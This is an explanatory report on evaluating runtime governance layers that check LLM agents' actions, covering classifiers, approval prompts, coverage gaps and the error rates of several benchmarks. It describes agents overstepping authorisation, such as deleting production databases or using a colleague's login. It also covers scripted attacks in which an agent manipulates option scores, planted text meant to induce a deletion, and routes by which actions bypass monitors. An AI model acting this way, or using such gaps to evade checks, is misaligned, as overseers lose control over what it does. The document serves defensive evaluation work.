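# Field evaluation of governance layers for LLM agents: human oversight and live red-teaming

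## What a governance layer does and what a field evaluation is

A governance layer is software that sits between an AI agent and the systems the agent can change. Whenever the agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending an email, the layer allows it, blocks it, alters it or refers it to a person. A field evaluation tests such a layer in the setting where people use it, or a close match, with real staff, tools and traffic. Developers more often use a micro-benchmark, a small set of scripted cases whose right answers they already know. People run field evaluations because a good score on a micro-benchmark may not carry over to a working office.

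### Agents and tool calls

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and let it choose its own next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. The agent acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. Engineers call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a subject of governance in its own right because the model can affect the outside world only through it.

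A governance layer acts after a request is written and before it is carried out. Checking the agent once before release is no substitute. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify beforehand.

A developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to "clean up what last night's failed import left behind". The agent lists the tables in the database, finds one named orders_old, concludes that the import created it, and writes the command DROP TABLE orders_old, which deletes the table and every row in it. But the accounts department still uses that table for refunds. The example is ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists attempted migrations against a production database (the live one a business runs on) among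 the company's own incidents, and the programmer Simon Willison gives clearing a production database as a typical accident with agents.

The shop's agent made an honest mistake about what the table was. Anthropic names three other causes of dangerous actions. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent may also obey instructions that an attacker hid in a file or web page (prompt injection), or the model may pursue a goal of its own. The command is the same in all four cases, so a layer that checks actions can stop it whatever the cause.

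### One action on its way through

The harness passes the DROP TABLE request to the layer before running it. This timing matters more than any other design choice, because a layer that reads the logs afterwards can raise an alarm but cannot prevent the deletion. Kaptein and colleagues note that some organisations can only check afterwards, because an outside supplier runs the agent and gives them only its logs. The agent must also be unable to bypass the layer. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to delete tables makes deletion less likely, but it doesn't block the command if the agent issues it anyway.

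The governance layer then checks the command. When a user runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in auto mode, fixed rules apply first. They immediately allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and edits inside the project folder, where version control keeps the earlier copies. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second model that judges whether to block them. Its written criteria treat whatever the agent picked on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The developer never named orders_old, so under these criteria the classifier should block the command.

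The agent then receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. It might ask the developer about the table. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and brings in a person. If it is running with nobody to ask, the process ends. Other layers escalate immediately with an approval prompt, which is a request for a person to allow or refuse that one action before it runs.

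*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six interventions besides allowing and blocking: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The layer at the shop could defer the deletion until a backup finishes, or modify the command so that it renames the table. These interventions are easier on the user than a block, but they make evaluation harder, because the evaluator must decide whether a renamed table counts as a success.

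Finally, the layer writes a log entry. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the entry contains the agent's identity, the steps so far, the relevant facts about other agents, the proposed action, the risk score and the response. An evaluator will get much of the data from this log, but it contains only the actions that reached the layer.

### Rules, classifiers and people

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same input, and an auditor can check them by hand, but they work poorly when the safety of an action depends on context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete all .tmp files in a project. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works, which can't be determined from the command itself. Similarly, a rule against DROP TABLE would protect the orders_old table but would also block every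 legitimate clean-up that uses the command.

Simple permission rules have a further weakness, which is that they ignore history. An agent may have permission to read customer records and permission to send email, and the harm lies in doing one after the other. To express this, Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent, P the steps it has taken, s* the action it now proposes, and Σ what the organisation knows about its other agents. The output is the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at A and the type of action and returns 0 or 1. With several policies the layer combines the outputs into one score:

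v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one policy returns 0.5 and another 0.2, the score v is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The paper interprets v as the probability that the action breaks at least one policy. That holds only if the violations are independent, and violations of two policies about the same deletion rarely are. So v works better as an alarm level than as a probability.

A classifier can weigh the request in context. Its designers choose what it receives, and that choice affects any test. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and the tools' output. The agent's arguments therefore cannot sway the classifier, and text that an attacker planted in a file does not reach it directly. However, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name orders_old in a query result or made it up. Wang and colleagues doubt the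 whole approach because an attacker who can manipulate one language model may manipulate the one that guards it, and because no model can use a fact that nobody wrote down, such as that accounts still needs the table. A language model may also answer the same question differently twice, so a tester has to run each case more than once.

Anthropic lets users set each action in its apps to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and people tend to regard approval as the safest setting. Kaptein and colleagues make what seems to be the essential point about any approval scheme, that the layer still determines when to request approval, what to show and what a "yes" permits. A prompt that reads "Run DROP TABLE orders_old?" requires much less of the developer's attention than one that adds "48,000 rows, last read this morning". People who answer many similar prompts also look less closely at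 each one (habituation), and Claude Code users approve the great majority of theirs.

Most working systems combine these mechanisms, and the mix is changing. As of April 2026, according to Wang and colleagues, no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Since 14 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans use the automated check by default instead of asking a person to approve each action. A person still steps in after the check repeatedly blocks actions, but no longer sees each risky action before it runs.

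### Layers that govern the options

Rules, classifiers and approval prompts all examine an action the agent has already proposed. Suppose the developer instead asks how to free disk space, and the agent offers three choices: delete orders_old, delete an archive table, or delete both. The agent also considered moving the tables to cheaper storage but left that option out. The developer may be authorized to delete both tables, so each option passes the rules, the developer chooses freely, and the log shows no violation. Yet by omitting the storage option, the agent has already decided that something will be deleted.

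de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this capacity selection power. It covers which options the agent generates, which of them a person sees, and the order and reasons that come with them. In their notation Y is the set of all admissible options and S, a subset of Y, is the surfaced set, meaning the options actually shown. An action filter tests the members of S. It never tests an option that is in Y and missing from S. The authors' name for the resulting failure is cosmetic alignment: every surfaced option satisfies the rules while outcomes drift away from what the organisation wanted.

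A layer that governs selection has to work earlier. The paper's design generates candidate options outside the agent, shortens the list by a procedure the agent does not control, checks the accompanying reasons, and keeps "no action" available as a valid outcome. The paper, written by staff at the bank Santander, claims that selection is often the dominant source of risk in regulated fields with irreversible decisions. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has yet compared the number of selection failures with the number of ordinary ones.

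### Four outcomes and two error rates

For a layer that only allows or blocks, every action it checks ends in one of four ways.

| | Layer allows it | Layer blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised action | Missed | Rightly blocked |
| Legitimate action | Rightly allowed | Falsely blocked |

The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the governance layer misses. The false block rate is the share of legitimate actions that it blocks. Anthropic uses the statistical names for these, false-negative rate and false-positive rate.

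The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the layer allows, and the false block rate is the share of legitimate actions that it blocks. If 20 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, a layer that misses 5 of them and blocks 100 legitimate actions has a miss rate of 25 per cent and a false block rate of about 1 per cent. It is right 98.95 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 99.8 per cent of a layer that allows everything. A layer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, but its agent does no work, so either rate alone is close to meaningless.

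Both rates also depend on which actions the evaluator thinks should have been stopped. Under Anthropic's criteria, deleting orders_old is unauthorised even if the table turns out to be useless, because the developer never asked for the deletion. An evaluator who labels actions by the damage they cause would count the same block as a false positive. A study therefore has to set its labelling standard before calculating either rate.

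### Three kinds of test

NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, distinguishes between model testing, red teaming and field testing in its glossary for ARIA, a pilot programme for assessing AI applications. The distinction also applies well to governance layers.

Scripted testing, which NIST calls "model testing", runs a fixed set of inputs. NIST says its purpose is to confirm claimed capabilities. For the shop, one test case would pair the developer's request with the DROP TABLE command and record "block" as the right answer. The test takes little effort to run and repeat, and it shows whether a new version of the layer does better than the old one on the cases the testers thought of.

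Red-teaming tests whether a determined opponent can make the layer fail. A red team is a group of people or programs authorized to attack the system. It might plant a line in the import's error log saying that orders_old is corrupt and needs deleting, and reword the line each time the layer blocks the deletion. NIST told its red teamers to reveal vulnerabilities and get the guardrails to fail. One successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but it doesn't show how often ordinary work would trigger it.

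Observation under regular use shows what happens when people do their jobs. NIST's field testers were not told to break anything. They used an application until they had the information they wanted, and NIST asks whether people meet helpful or harmful content along the way. The equivalent at the shop is to count bad deletions over some months, count good deletions that the layer stopped, and check whether developers switch the layer off. Serious errors may be so rare that a month without one proves little, so a field evaluation often adds live red-teaming and planted tests. Planted tests are harmful-looking items put into the normal flow that have no real effect if someone misses them.

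The testers in NIST's pilot talked to chatbots about television plots, meals and travel, so this report uses the pilot more for its definitions than as a model to copy. Under one especially useful definition, an application violates a guardrail if it either releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content. All three kinds of test should measure both error rates.

### The arrangement under test

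Suppose the layer escalates the deletion of orders_old and the developer, busy with something else, clicks "approve", so the table is deleted. Now suppose the classifier wrongly allows the command, but the agent's database account lacks permission to delete tables, so the table survives. A score for the classifier alone would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure, even though the table was lost only in the first.

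Anthropic divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and warns that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a weakness in any of the other three. Wang and colleagues cite Replit, a coding platform whose agent deleted a production database in July 2025. They trace the deletion to a configuration that granted write access to live systems during a development task.

The parts also affect one another. A blocked agent tries another route, and a developer who gets too many approval prompts clicks "always allow", so no human reviews later actions of that type. An agent that can write code might write a script that connects directly to the database, and the layer may then never receive the request. Kaptein and colleagues concede that they assume, and have not proved, that the system's architecture routes every action through the layer. When work is handed to a subagent,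 the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so a deletion that no human requested looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier at the handover.

A field evaluation tests the agent, the governance layer, the interface and the person together, with the permissions they have at the time. If the shop swaps the model, rewrites the approval prompt or gives the agent a more powerful database account, the old error rates may no longer apply.

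## What a small benchmark shows and what it leaves out

*Towards Selection as Power*, which Santander's AI Lab published in February 2026, tests a governance layer on a micro-benchmark of 15 tasks and five scripted attacks, with no human participants. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz switched off the layer's safeguards one at a time and reported the results in enough detail for readers to check them. Some of the findings hold up, but one headline figure does not match the paper's formula for it.

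The layer is meant to limit selection power, the agent's control over which options reach a person and how they are presented. Its design separates autonomy into three quantities, for cognition, selection and action, and aims to let the agent reason freely while limiting its control over the other two.

### How the pipeline works

A program outside the agent, the Candidate Expansion and Freezing Layer, generates the options the agent considers. It has no goals, does not learn, keeps no memory between runs, and deliberately produces more options than anyone needs. For the shop's request for more disk space, it might list deleting orders_old, deleting the archive table, compressing both, and moving both to cheaper storage. The agent scores every option on several axes (utility, risk and stability in the experiments) and writes reasons for and against each one, but it cannot add or remove options.

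A fixed program called the reducer then shortens the list in six steps:

1. It removes options that break a hard rule.
2. It checks how widely the scores spread. If the spread exceeds a limit, it rescales the scores or gives every option equal weight, so that the agent gains nothing by giving its favourite an enormous score. The authors call this the variance clamp.
3. It drops any option that another option matches on every axis and beats on at least one.
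4. It caps the number of options from any one category.
5. It drops options that score below a minimum on any axis.
6. It draws the final set by a weighted lottery.

The random number for the lottery comes from outside the agent. The system commits to it cryptographically before the agent scores anything and reveals it only at the draw, so the agent cannot tailor its scores to the result.

Next, the presentation gate checks what the person will see. Every option needs at least one argument for it, one against it, and disclosures such as its risks. If anything is missing, the gate blocks the output. The gate also shuffles the order. Each component emits a flag (nominal, degraded or critical), and repeated anomalies trip a circuit breaker that slows or stops output until a person reviews the problem.

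This design takes the power to select options away from the agent and gives much of it to whoever writes the generator. If those programmers never thought of cheaper storage, the developer at the shop still won't see that option.

### Tasks, attacks and metrics

The benchmark had five tasks in each of three financial scenarios: fraud detection, monitoring of payments infrastructure, and analysis for a quarterly business review. The options in every task were AI agents from a small fixed pool, each with numbers for risk, stability, latency and auditability. The paper does not name the model that did the scoring.

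To find out what each component of the layer contributes, the authors ran an ablation study with twelve variants, each with a component removed, weakened or tightened. They also scripted five attacks by the scoring agent. The success rates below are averages over the layer's configurations.

| Attack | What the agent does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation | Multiplies the scores of the options it favours | 0.833 |
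| Threshold bracketing | Sets every score just above the minimum, so that all options survive and look alike | 0.748 |
| Framing skew | Writes more arguments for its favourites than against them | 0.300 |
| Ordering | Adds information to its reasons that tries to influence the display order | 0.000 |
| Entropy probing | Varies the scale of its scores from run to run to test the lottery | 0.344 |

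None of the attacks leaves out an option, although omission is the authors' leading example of selection power. They reason that the agent cannot omit options because it does not generate them. That is true of the agent, but the generator remains untested. Testing it would require compiling an independent list of good options for each task and counting how many the generator found.

The evaluation has five metrics. With S for the surfaced set and r(y) for the reasons attached to option y, they are:

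- Selection Risk Index = the largest value, over all options y, of P(y ∈ S) − 1/|S|
- Framing Entropy = H(features of r(y)), where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of variety
- Attack Success Rate = successful attacks ÷ attack runs
- Governance Debt = (runs ending in "no action" + blocked runs) ÷ all runs
- Quality Degradation Visibility = P(a degraded or critical flag, given a drop in quality)

An attack succeeds if it biases what the person would see without triggering a block. The authors set no minimum size for the bias.

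### What the ablations found

| Configuration | Attack success | Governance Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard on | 0.453 | 0.011 |
| Variance clamp off | 0.493 | 0.033 |
| Category caps off | 0.573 | 0.000 |
| Exploration quota off | 0.453 | 0.000 |
| Agent sees the random number early | 0.453 | 0.033 |
| Presentation gate off | 0.480 | 0.044 |
| Circuit breaker off | 0.480 | 0.044 |
| Agent sees the reducer's thresholds | 0.493 | 0.000 |
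| Very strict risk rule | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Extra disclosure required | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Oversensitive circuit breaker | 0.480 | 0.022 |
| Several stresses at once | 0.426 | 0.000 |

A further variant gave the layer an empty pool of options, so it had nothing to surface.

Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.453 with every safeguard on and 0.480 with the presentation gate off. The paper does not state the number of runs, but these rates fit 34 and 36 successes in 75, which is the total if each attack ran once on each task. In that case, only two more attacks succeeded with the gate off. Even if all 75 runs were independent, the 95 per cent interval around 0.453 would be about 0.35 to 0.57, so the experiment cannot show whether the gate helps against these attacks.

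Governance Debt looks just as noisy. The gate and the circuit breaker both exist to stop output, yet the share of stopped runs rose from 0.011 to 0.044 when either was switched off, which is probably a change from one run to four out of 90. The paper's discussion nevertheless says that disabling the gate reduces governance activation, the opposite of what its table shows. It also says that revealing the random number makes the layer measurably more vulnerable, although attack success stayed at 0.453.

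The results for variance inflation are much clearer. The attack succeeded in 0.833 of its runs and the layer stopped the other 0.167, so it succeeded every time the layer produced output, including the runs with the variance clamp on, which was built to defeat this attack. The authors say the rise in attack success from 0.453 to 0.493 without the clamp confirms that it works. But variance inflation had almost no failures left to turn into successes, so nearly all of the rise must have come from other attacks.

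Framing Entropy is hard to interpret because more varied reasons can accompany a successful attack. Its average was 1.264 with no attack and 2.223 under threshold bracketing. No configuration removed all the safeguards. The authors claim in the abstract to improve on conventional pipelines that rank options by a single score, but they did not run one.

### Why visibility was always 1.0

Quality Degradation Visibility was 1.0 in every configuration, even with the circuit breaker disabled. The authors present this as evidence that the layer "fails loud", meaning that it does not get worse unnoticed.

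The metric counts only runs in which the layer's own detectors find a drop in quality. If quality drops ten times, the detectors find four of the drops, and the layer flags all four, the metric is 4/4, or 1.0, although six drops went undetected. The metric assumes correct detection, as the paper acknowledges. A score of 1.0 therefore shows only that the layer flags the drops it detects, which is worth checking but is a much weaker result than flagging every drop. In the same experiment, 45 per cent of attacks on the fully protected layer biased the output without causing a block. To measure visibility, an evaluator has to plant drops of known size and count how many the layer flags.

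### The concentration index does not add up

The Selection Risk Index is meant to show whether one option gets into the surfaced set more often than it should. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the index cannot exceed 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of surfaced options. That ceiling is 0.8 for five options and 0.833 for six. The reported value with every safeguard on is 0.814, so some runs must have surfaced six or more options.

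The paper sets the lottery's parameters to m = 2 and k = 1 without fully defining them. The ablation that removes the exploration quota sets k to 0, which suggests that the lottery picks two options and adds one exploratory option. With three surfaced options, the index could not exceed 0.667, but even the average for runs without an attack is 0.680. Either m and k mean something else or the code computes a different quantity from the printed formula.

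The index also has a more basic problem. The paper states that zero means no option is privileged, but the index can be nonzero even when the layer treats every option equally. If the layer surfaces all six of six candidates every time, each has a probability of 1 and the index reaches its ceiling of 0.833. If it instead draws two of ten candidates by a fair lottery, each has a probability of 0.2 and the index is −0.3. The protocol also calls for computing metrics per run. Within a single run, an option is either in the set or out of it, so the index would depend only on the size of the set.

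This matters because the paper's main conclusion is about inclusion probabilities. The authors concede that the layer leaves selection concentrated, but claim it prevents "deterministic capture", in which an agent can get its preferred option surfaced with a probability close to 1. If the surfaced set had six options, an index of 0.814 would put the most favoured option's inclusion probability at 0.814 + 0.167 = 0.98. That option may not be the one the agent wanted, so the result neither proves capture nor rules it out. A direct test would repeat each task many times with fresh random numbers and report how often the agent's target appeared.

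### What the authors did not test

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call their evaluation a stress test and acknowledge that most combinations of attack and configuration had too few runs for stable estimates or confidence intervals. They add that a small pool of options may exaggerate concentration, and they did not measure the delay that the extra steps would cause.

The experiment also had no human participants, so it did not test whether balanced reasons and a shuffled order change what people choose, how much work the disclosures create, or how people behave after seeing hundreds of such screens. It tested whether the presentation gate enforces its format, but not whether the format helps readers, which is the gate's only purpose. Testing that would require experiments on how people choose from agent-made lists.

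The benchmark also leaves out adaptive adversaries. The threat model describes an agent that knows the whole architecture and changes its strategy after each run, but the five attacks are fixed scripts. The authors leave attackers that remember earlier runs for future work. An adaptive attacker would presumably drop the ordering attack, which never worked, and use variance inflation every time.

### When the answer key comes from the policy

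Every scripted test needs correct answers, and software testers call their source the oracle. If developers derive the oracle from the same policy they built into the layer, a high score shows that the code follows the policy, but not that the policy is good. This circularity affects many synthetic evaluations and is easiest to see where researchers ran a second test with someone else's answers.

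Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a layer that returns "allow", "review" or "deny" by fixed rules. A denial overrides everything else, an unknown action goes to review, and an action that needs evidence, such as an approved change ticket, goes to review if the evidence is missing. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the layer was right 98.88 per cent of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. Two ordinary access-control systems scored 59 and 49 per cent. But the authors acknowledge that their oracle, which supplies the correct answers, encodes the same evidence and review rules that VeriWeave enforces. The access-control systems have no such rules, so they were bound to score lower.

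VeriWeave's developers then wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, which two people labelled independently without seeing any system's answers. The two agreed on every case, and VeriWeave's accuracy against their labels was 80 per cent. All 30 of its errors were needless reviews, so it sent a person 37.5 per cent of the 80 cases that the annotators had marked "allow". The developers' provisional labels were also stricter than the annotators' on 30 cases, so VeriWeave would apparently have scored close to 100 per cent against those. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model, scored 97 per cent against the annotators' labels and also allowed nothing that they wanted stopped.

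VeriWeave's mistakes were on the safe side, but Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, found dangerous ones in his own layer. The layer checks file changes that a coding agent proposes and blocks any that set off a detector, for instance by containing a password or writing outside the permitted folder. He wrote 174 test cases himself. The layer let through none of the 63 changes it was supposed to block outright, but it let through 7 of the 24 that needed human review. After he fixed the detectors, the next run let through none that needed review.

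Zabolotnii then had a model from another vendor write 124 new cases. It received the policy and a public description of the checks, but not the layer's code, the earlier cases or any results. The layer let through 35 of the 79 harmful changes. Zabolotnii examined each one and attributed two to faults in the test set-up. Eleven contained well-known placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and six fell outside what the detectors claim to cover. That left 16 real misses out of 62, a miss rate of 26 per cent (interval 17 to 38 per cent). Most were passwords in unusual places or tricks for silencing a test suite. He concludes that the layer scored its earlier zeros because those cases used patterns it was already built to recognise.

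### Zeros that come from the simulation

The choice of test cases in a simulation can also determine the result. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a governance layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. The layer blocked 490 of 507 unauthorised actions and none of the 493 authorised ones. The researchers attribute the absence of false blocks to the simulation's clear separation between authorised and unauthorised actions, and they expect false blocks in real deployments. All five comparison systems also had no false blocks, including one that had no governance and never blocked anything. More trials of the same kind would still show no false blocks, because the simulation contains no borderline requests like the shop's DROP TABLE command.

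The layer's detection of violations during execution has a similar problem. It caught 61.3 per cent of them, but the simulated monitor detects a violation with a probability that the researchers set in advance for each environment, and their formula predicted about 60 per cent. To address the objection that this is circular, they varied the setting from 0 to 1, and detection rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent. Unsafe continuation falls as detection rises, although the researchers describe a genuine trade-off between the two. The drawback of a sensitive monitor is false alarms, which the sweep did not report. In the test of human approval, the program drew the approvals at random, so the perfect block rate shows that the layer waits for approval but does not measure how well a person decides when to give it.

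*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports a detection rate of 99.81 per cent over 1,033 scenarios. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the governance logs and judged the results. The researchers used separate prompts and hid the labels from the judge, but models from one family may share blind spots, and the test omits any kind of violation they did not generate.

MI9's false positive rate of 0.0121 per cent is not comparable with the false block rate either, because it is the number of false positives divided by the number of detections. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the layer caught 15 harmful actions and blocked 100 legitimate ones. Its false block rate was about 1 per cent, but MI9's formula would give 100 ÷ 115, or 87 per cent. In a test made up almost entirely of violations, the same formula gives a tiny figure even for a layer that would often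 block legitimate work in an office, because the test contains few legitimate actions to block.

### What small benchmarks do well

Micro-benchmarks are still useful. They need little time or hardware: Qin and colleagues ran their full suite in about four and a half hours on one desktop computer. They are also repeatable, so a team can rerun the same cases after every change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest comparing the decisions before and after a policy update and inspecting every case that has become newly allowed, newly denied or newly subject to review. A team can't do this with live traffic, because the traffic changes from week to week.

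Scripted cases can also cover events that are too rare to wait for. Wang, Singhal and colleagues defend their synthetic scenarios by arguing that critical failures may never appear in a limited set of real logs. They still call for validation in live production and adversarial testing of the layer itself.

A micro-benchmark is probably most useful for isolating the effect of one component. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the evidence check from VeriWeave, wrongly allowed actions rose from zero to 28.7 per cent of all cases. Removing the check for contradictory evidence raised them to only 0.08 per cent. The exact percentages depend on how many cases of each kind the generator produced, but the experiment shows that the layer fails badly without the evidence check, and it would be reckless to test this by switching the check off in a live system.

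Zabolotnii used the same approach to settle a question about how to combine alarms. One common method adds them up and allows the action if

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ

where each m is 1 if that detector raises an alarm and 0 otherwise, each w is a positive weight, and τ is the threshold for refusal. With example weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, no single alarm can stop anything, and this rule let through 56 of the 63 changes that required a block. Zabolotnii proved that the weighted sum makes the same decisions as "block on any alarm" exactly when τ is no larger than the smallest weight, provided that each detector is the only one to fire in some case. At or below that value, one alarm is always enough to refuse. If τ is higher than some weight, a change that sets off only that detector gets through. On the 124 independently written cases, a weighted sum with a suitably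 low threshold let through the same 35 changes as the strict rule. The remaining failures therefore came from missing detectors, and no amount of work on the decision rule would have fixed them.

A bad result on a micro-benchmark also tends to be more informative than a good one. Variance inflation beat Santander's reducer on 15 simple tasks, so there is little reason to expect the reducer to resist it in a busy bank. A perfect score is weaker evidence of how a layer will perform in use, especially after developers have fixed the layer using the cases that exposed its faults. Those cases can still catch the same faults if they return, but to estimate how often the layer will miss something new, developers need a held-out set written by someone else or actions from real use.

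## Measuring coverage, missed actions and false blocks on real traffic

Real traffic contains cases that nobody wrote to suit the layer, but its actions come unlabelled and very few are harmful. An evaluator has to find out which actions the layer checks, then have people label a sample of its decisions, before calculating error rates. Published results for Claude Code's auto mode show how much these steps matter. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17 per cent at launch, and an independent stress test soon afterwards measured 81 per cent.

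### Which actions the layer checks

Coverage is the share of an agent's consequential actions that the layer checks. The layer's log omits actions that bypassed it, so the evaluator needs a second record from another source. At the shop, the database's audit log records every table deletion. If the agent's account deleted a table and the layer's log has no matching entry, the deletion bypassed the layer.

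In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) turn this comparison into a general method. They list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including tool calls over a network, subprocesses, direct network connections and jobs left with a scheduler. They then have the harness carry out 15 fixed actions in each of eight arrangements, one with no control and seven with controls in front of the harness, inside it, or in the kernel (the core of the operating system). Some of the seven share a position but differ in what they block or inspect. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened. Comparing its record with the control's log shows whether an action was checked by the control, bypassed it, or was prevented by something outside the policy, such as a network filter.

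One arrangement combined the harness's own permission checks with a gateway in front of the tool servers. It checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect unchecked. A control inside the kernel checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. Together the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. By design, a control in the kernel can cover 13 of the 15 routes, but this one checked only seven, so an evaluator should measure the installed product and not rely on its design.

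The test exercised only four of the 15 routes, and the outcomes for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. An action counts as "checked" if it reached the control, even if the control judged it wrongly. In a live office, the kernel record would also include activity from unrelated programs, so it helps to give the agent its own user account.

Coverage gaps can be mundane. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer's case study of 118 failures by coding agents, describes an agent that removed a personal identifier from a file and then copied the identifier into the change-log entry about the removal. The secret scanner did not check that entry.

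Coverage belongs in the miss rate as well. If the layer checks a share c of the harmful actions and misses a share m of those it checks, then

end-to-end miss rate = (1 − c) + c × m

A layer that checks 80 per cent of harmful actions and misses 10 per cent of those has an end-to-end miss rate of 28 per cent. Most of that comes from actions it never checked, so wider coverage would help more than a better classifier.

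### Labelling decisions without seeing the verdict

Reviewers need the user's request, the steps so far, the proposed action, and facts that the layer may have lacked, such as who uses the table. They should not see whether the layer allowed the action, because that could sway them. Two people should label each action separately, and a third should settle disagreements. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, used only one adjudicator, who rated all the agents' messages and re-read two of them knowing which agent and condition they came from. The study therefore has no estimate of how often the first ratings were wrong.

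Some labels are also easier to agree on than others. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) had Claude label 128 test scenarios twice. The two passes agreed on what the task authorised in all 128 scenarios, but agreed on whether the attack was harmful in only 104. Two passes by one model are weak evidence about human reviewers, but the result is a reason to label authorisation first and record severity separately.

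Reviewers should label sessions as well as single actions. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) analyses eight classes of violation in which each action is permissible but the combination is not. It finds that approving tool calls one at a time catches none of them. An evaluator who labels only single actions would record no misses in such a session.

### Anthropic's figures at launch

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In its engineering post, Anthropic reported a false block rate of 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and a miss rate of 17 per cent on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

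The false block rate is fairly precise. If it comes from 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. The post does not say whether the 10,000 include calls that skip the classifier, such as file searches. If they do, the rate among checked actions is higher.

The miss rate is much less certain. Anthropic gives no counts, but 17 per cent of 52 is about nine misses, which gives an interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The figure of nine is itself an inference, and Anthropic may have averaged several runs, because the 6.6 per cent miss rate reported for the classifier's first stage does not correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52.

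The interval also assumes a random sample, but the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier is also more likely to miss actions that people overlook, the true miss rate is higher than 17 per cent.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the branch's history. At the shop, the same mistake would be identifying that DROP TABLE destroys data but treating the request to clean up as permission to run it.

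Outside researchers rarely have private sessions in which to find such cases. Lim and Neo (2026) offer a partial substitute in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut real public coding sessions partway through and had a second model continue as the user, steering the agent towards a situation in which it might overstep. When a judge model compared transcripts with other real sessions, it chose the continuations as more realistic about as often as the originals they came from (42 against 43 per cent). It chose scenarios built from scratch 29 per cent of the time. Even with steering, the three agents used a colleague's login in only 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions. These cases could enlarge a set of 52, but their frequency does not show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the researchers steered the sessions.

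### Why a stress test found 81 per cent

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many targets they might cover, and whether they concerned a test or live system. A fixed rule based on owner, ticket number and environment determined which targets the user had authorised. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated commands and attempted 253 actions that changed something.

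| | Anthropic at launch | Stress test, all actions | Stress test, checked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that should have been stopped | 52 | 142 | 91 |
| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Legitimate actions | 10,000* | 111 | 69 |
| False block rate | 0.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% |

*All tool calls in Anthropic's traffic sample.

The 81.0 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of 73.8 to 87.4 per cent. This does not overlap with the interval for Anthropic's figure, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

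The case mix explains much of the difference in miss rates. Anthropic's cases arose in ordinary work, while the stress test by Ji and colleagues placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side, with names that often differed by little more than a ticket number or an owner's initial. Auto mode's classifier does not receive tool output, so it often cannot check who owns a job. The miss rate was lower on clearer cases, at 11 per cent for the plainly dangerous commands that Anthropic later showed to 1,053 paid testers. In the stress test, 78 of the 115 misses came from the task of deleting stored files, and without that task the miss rate falls to 64 per cent.

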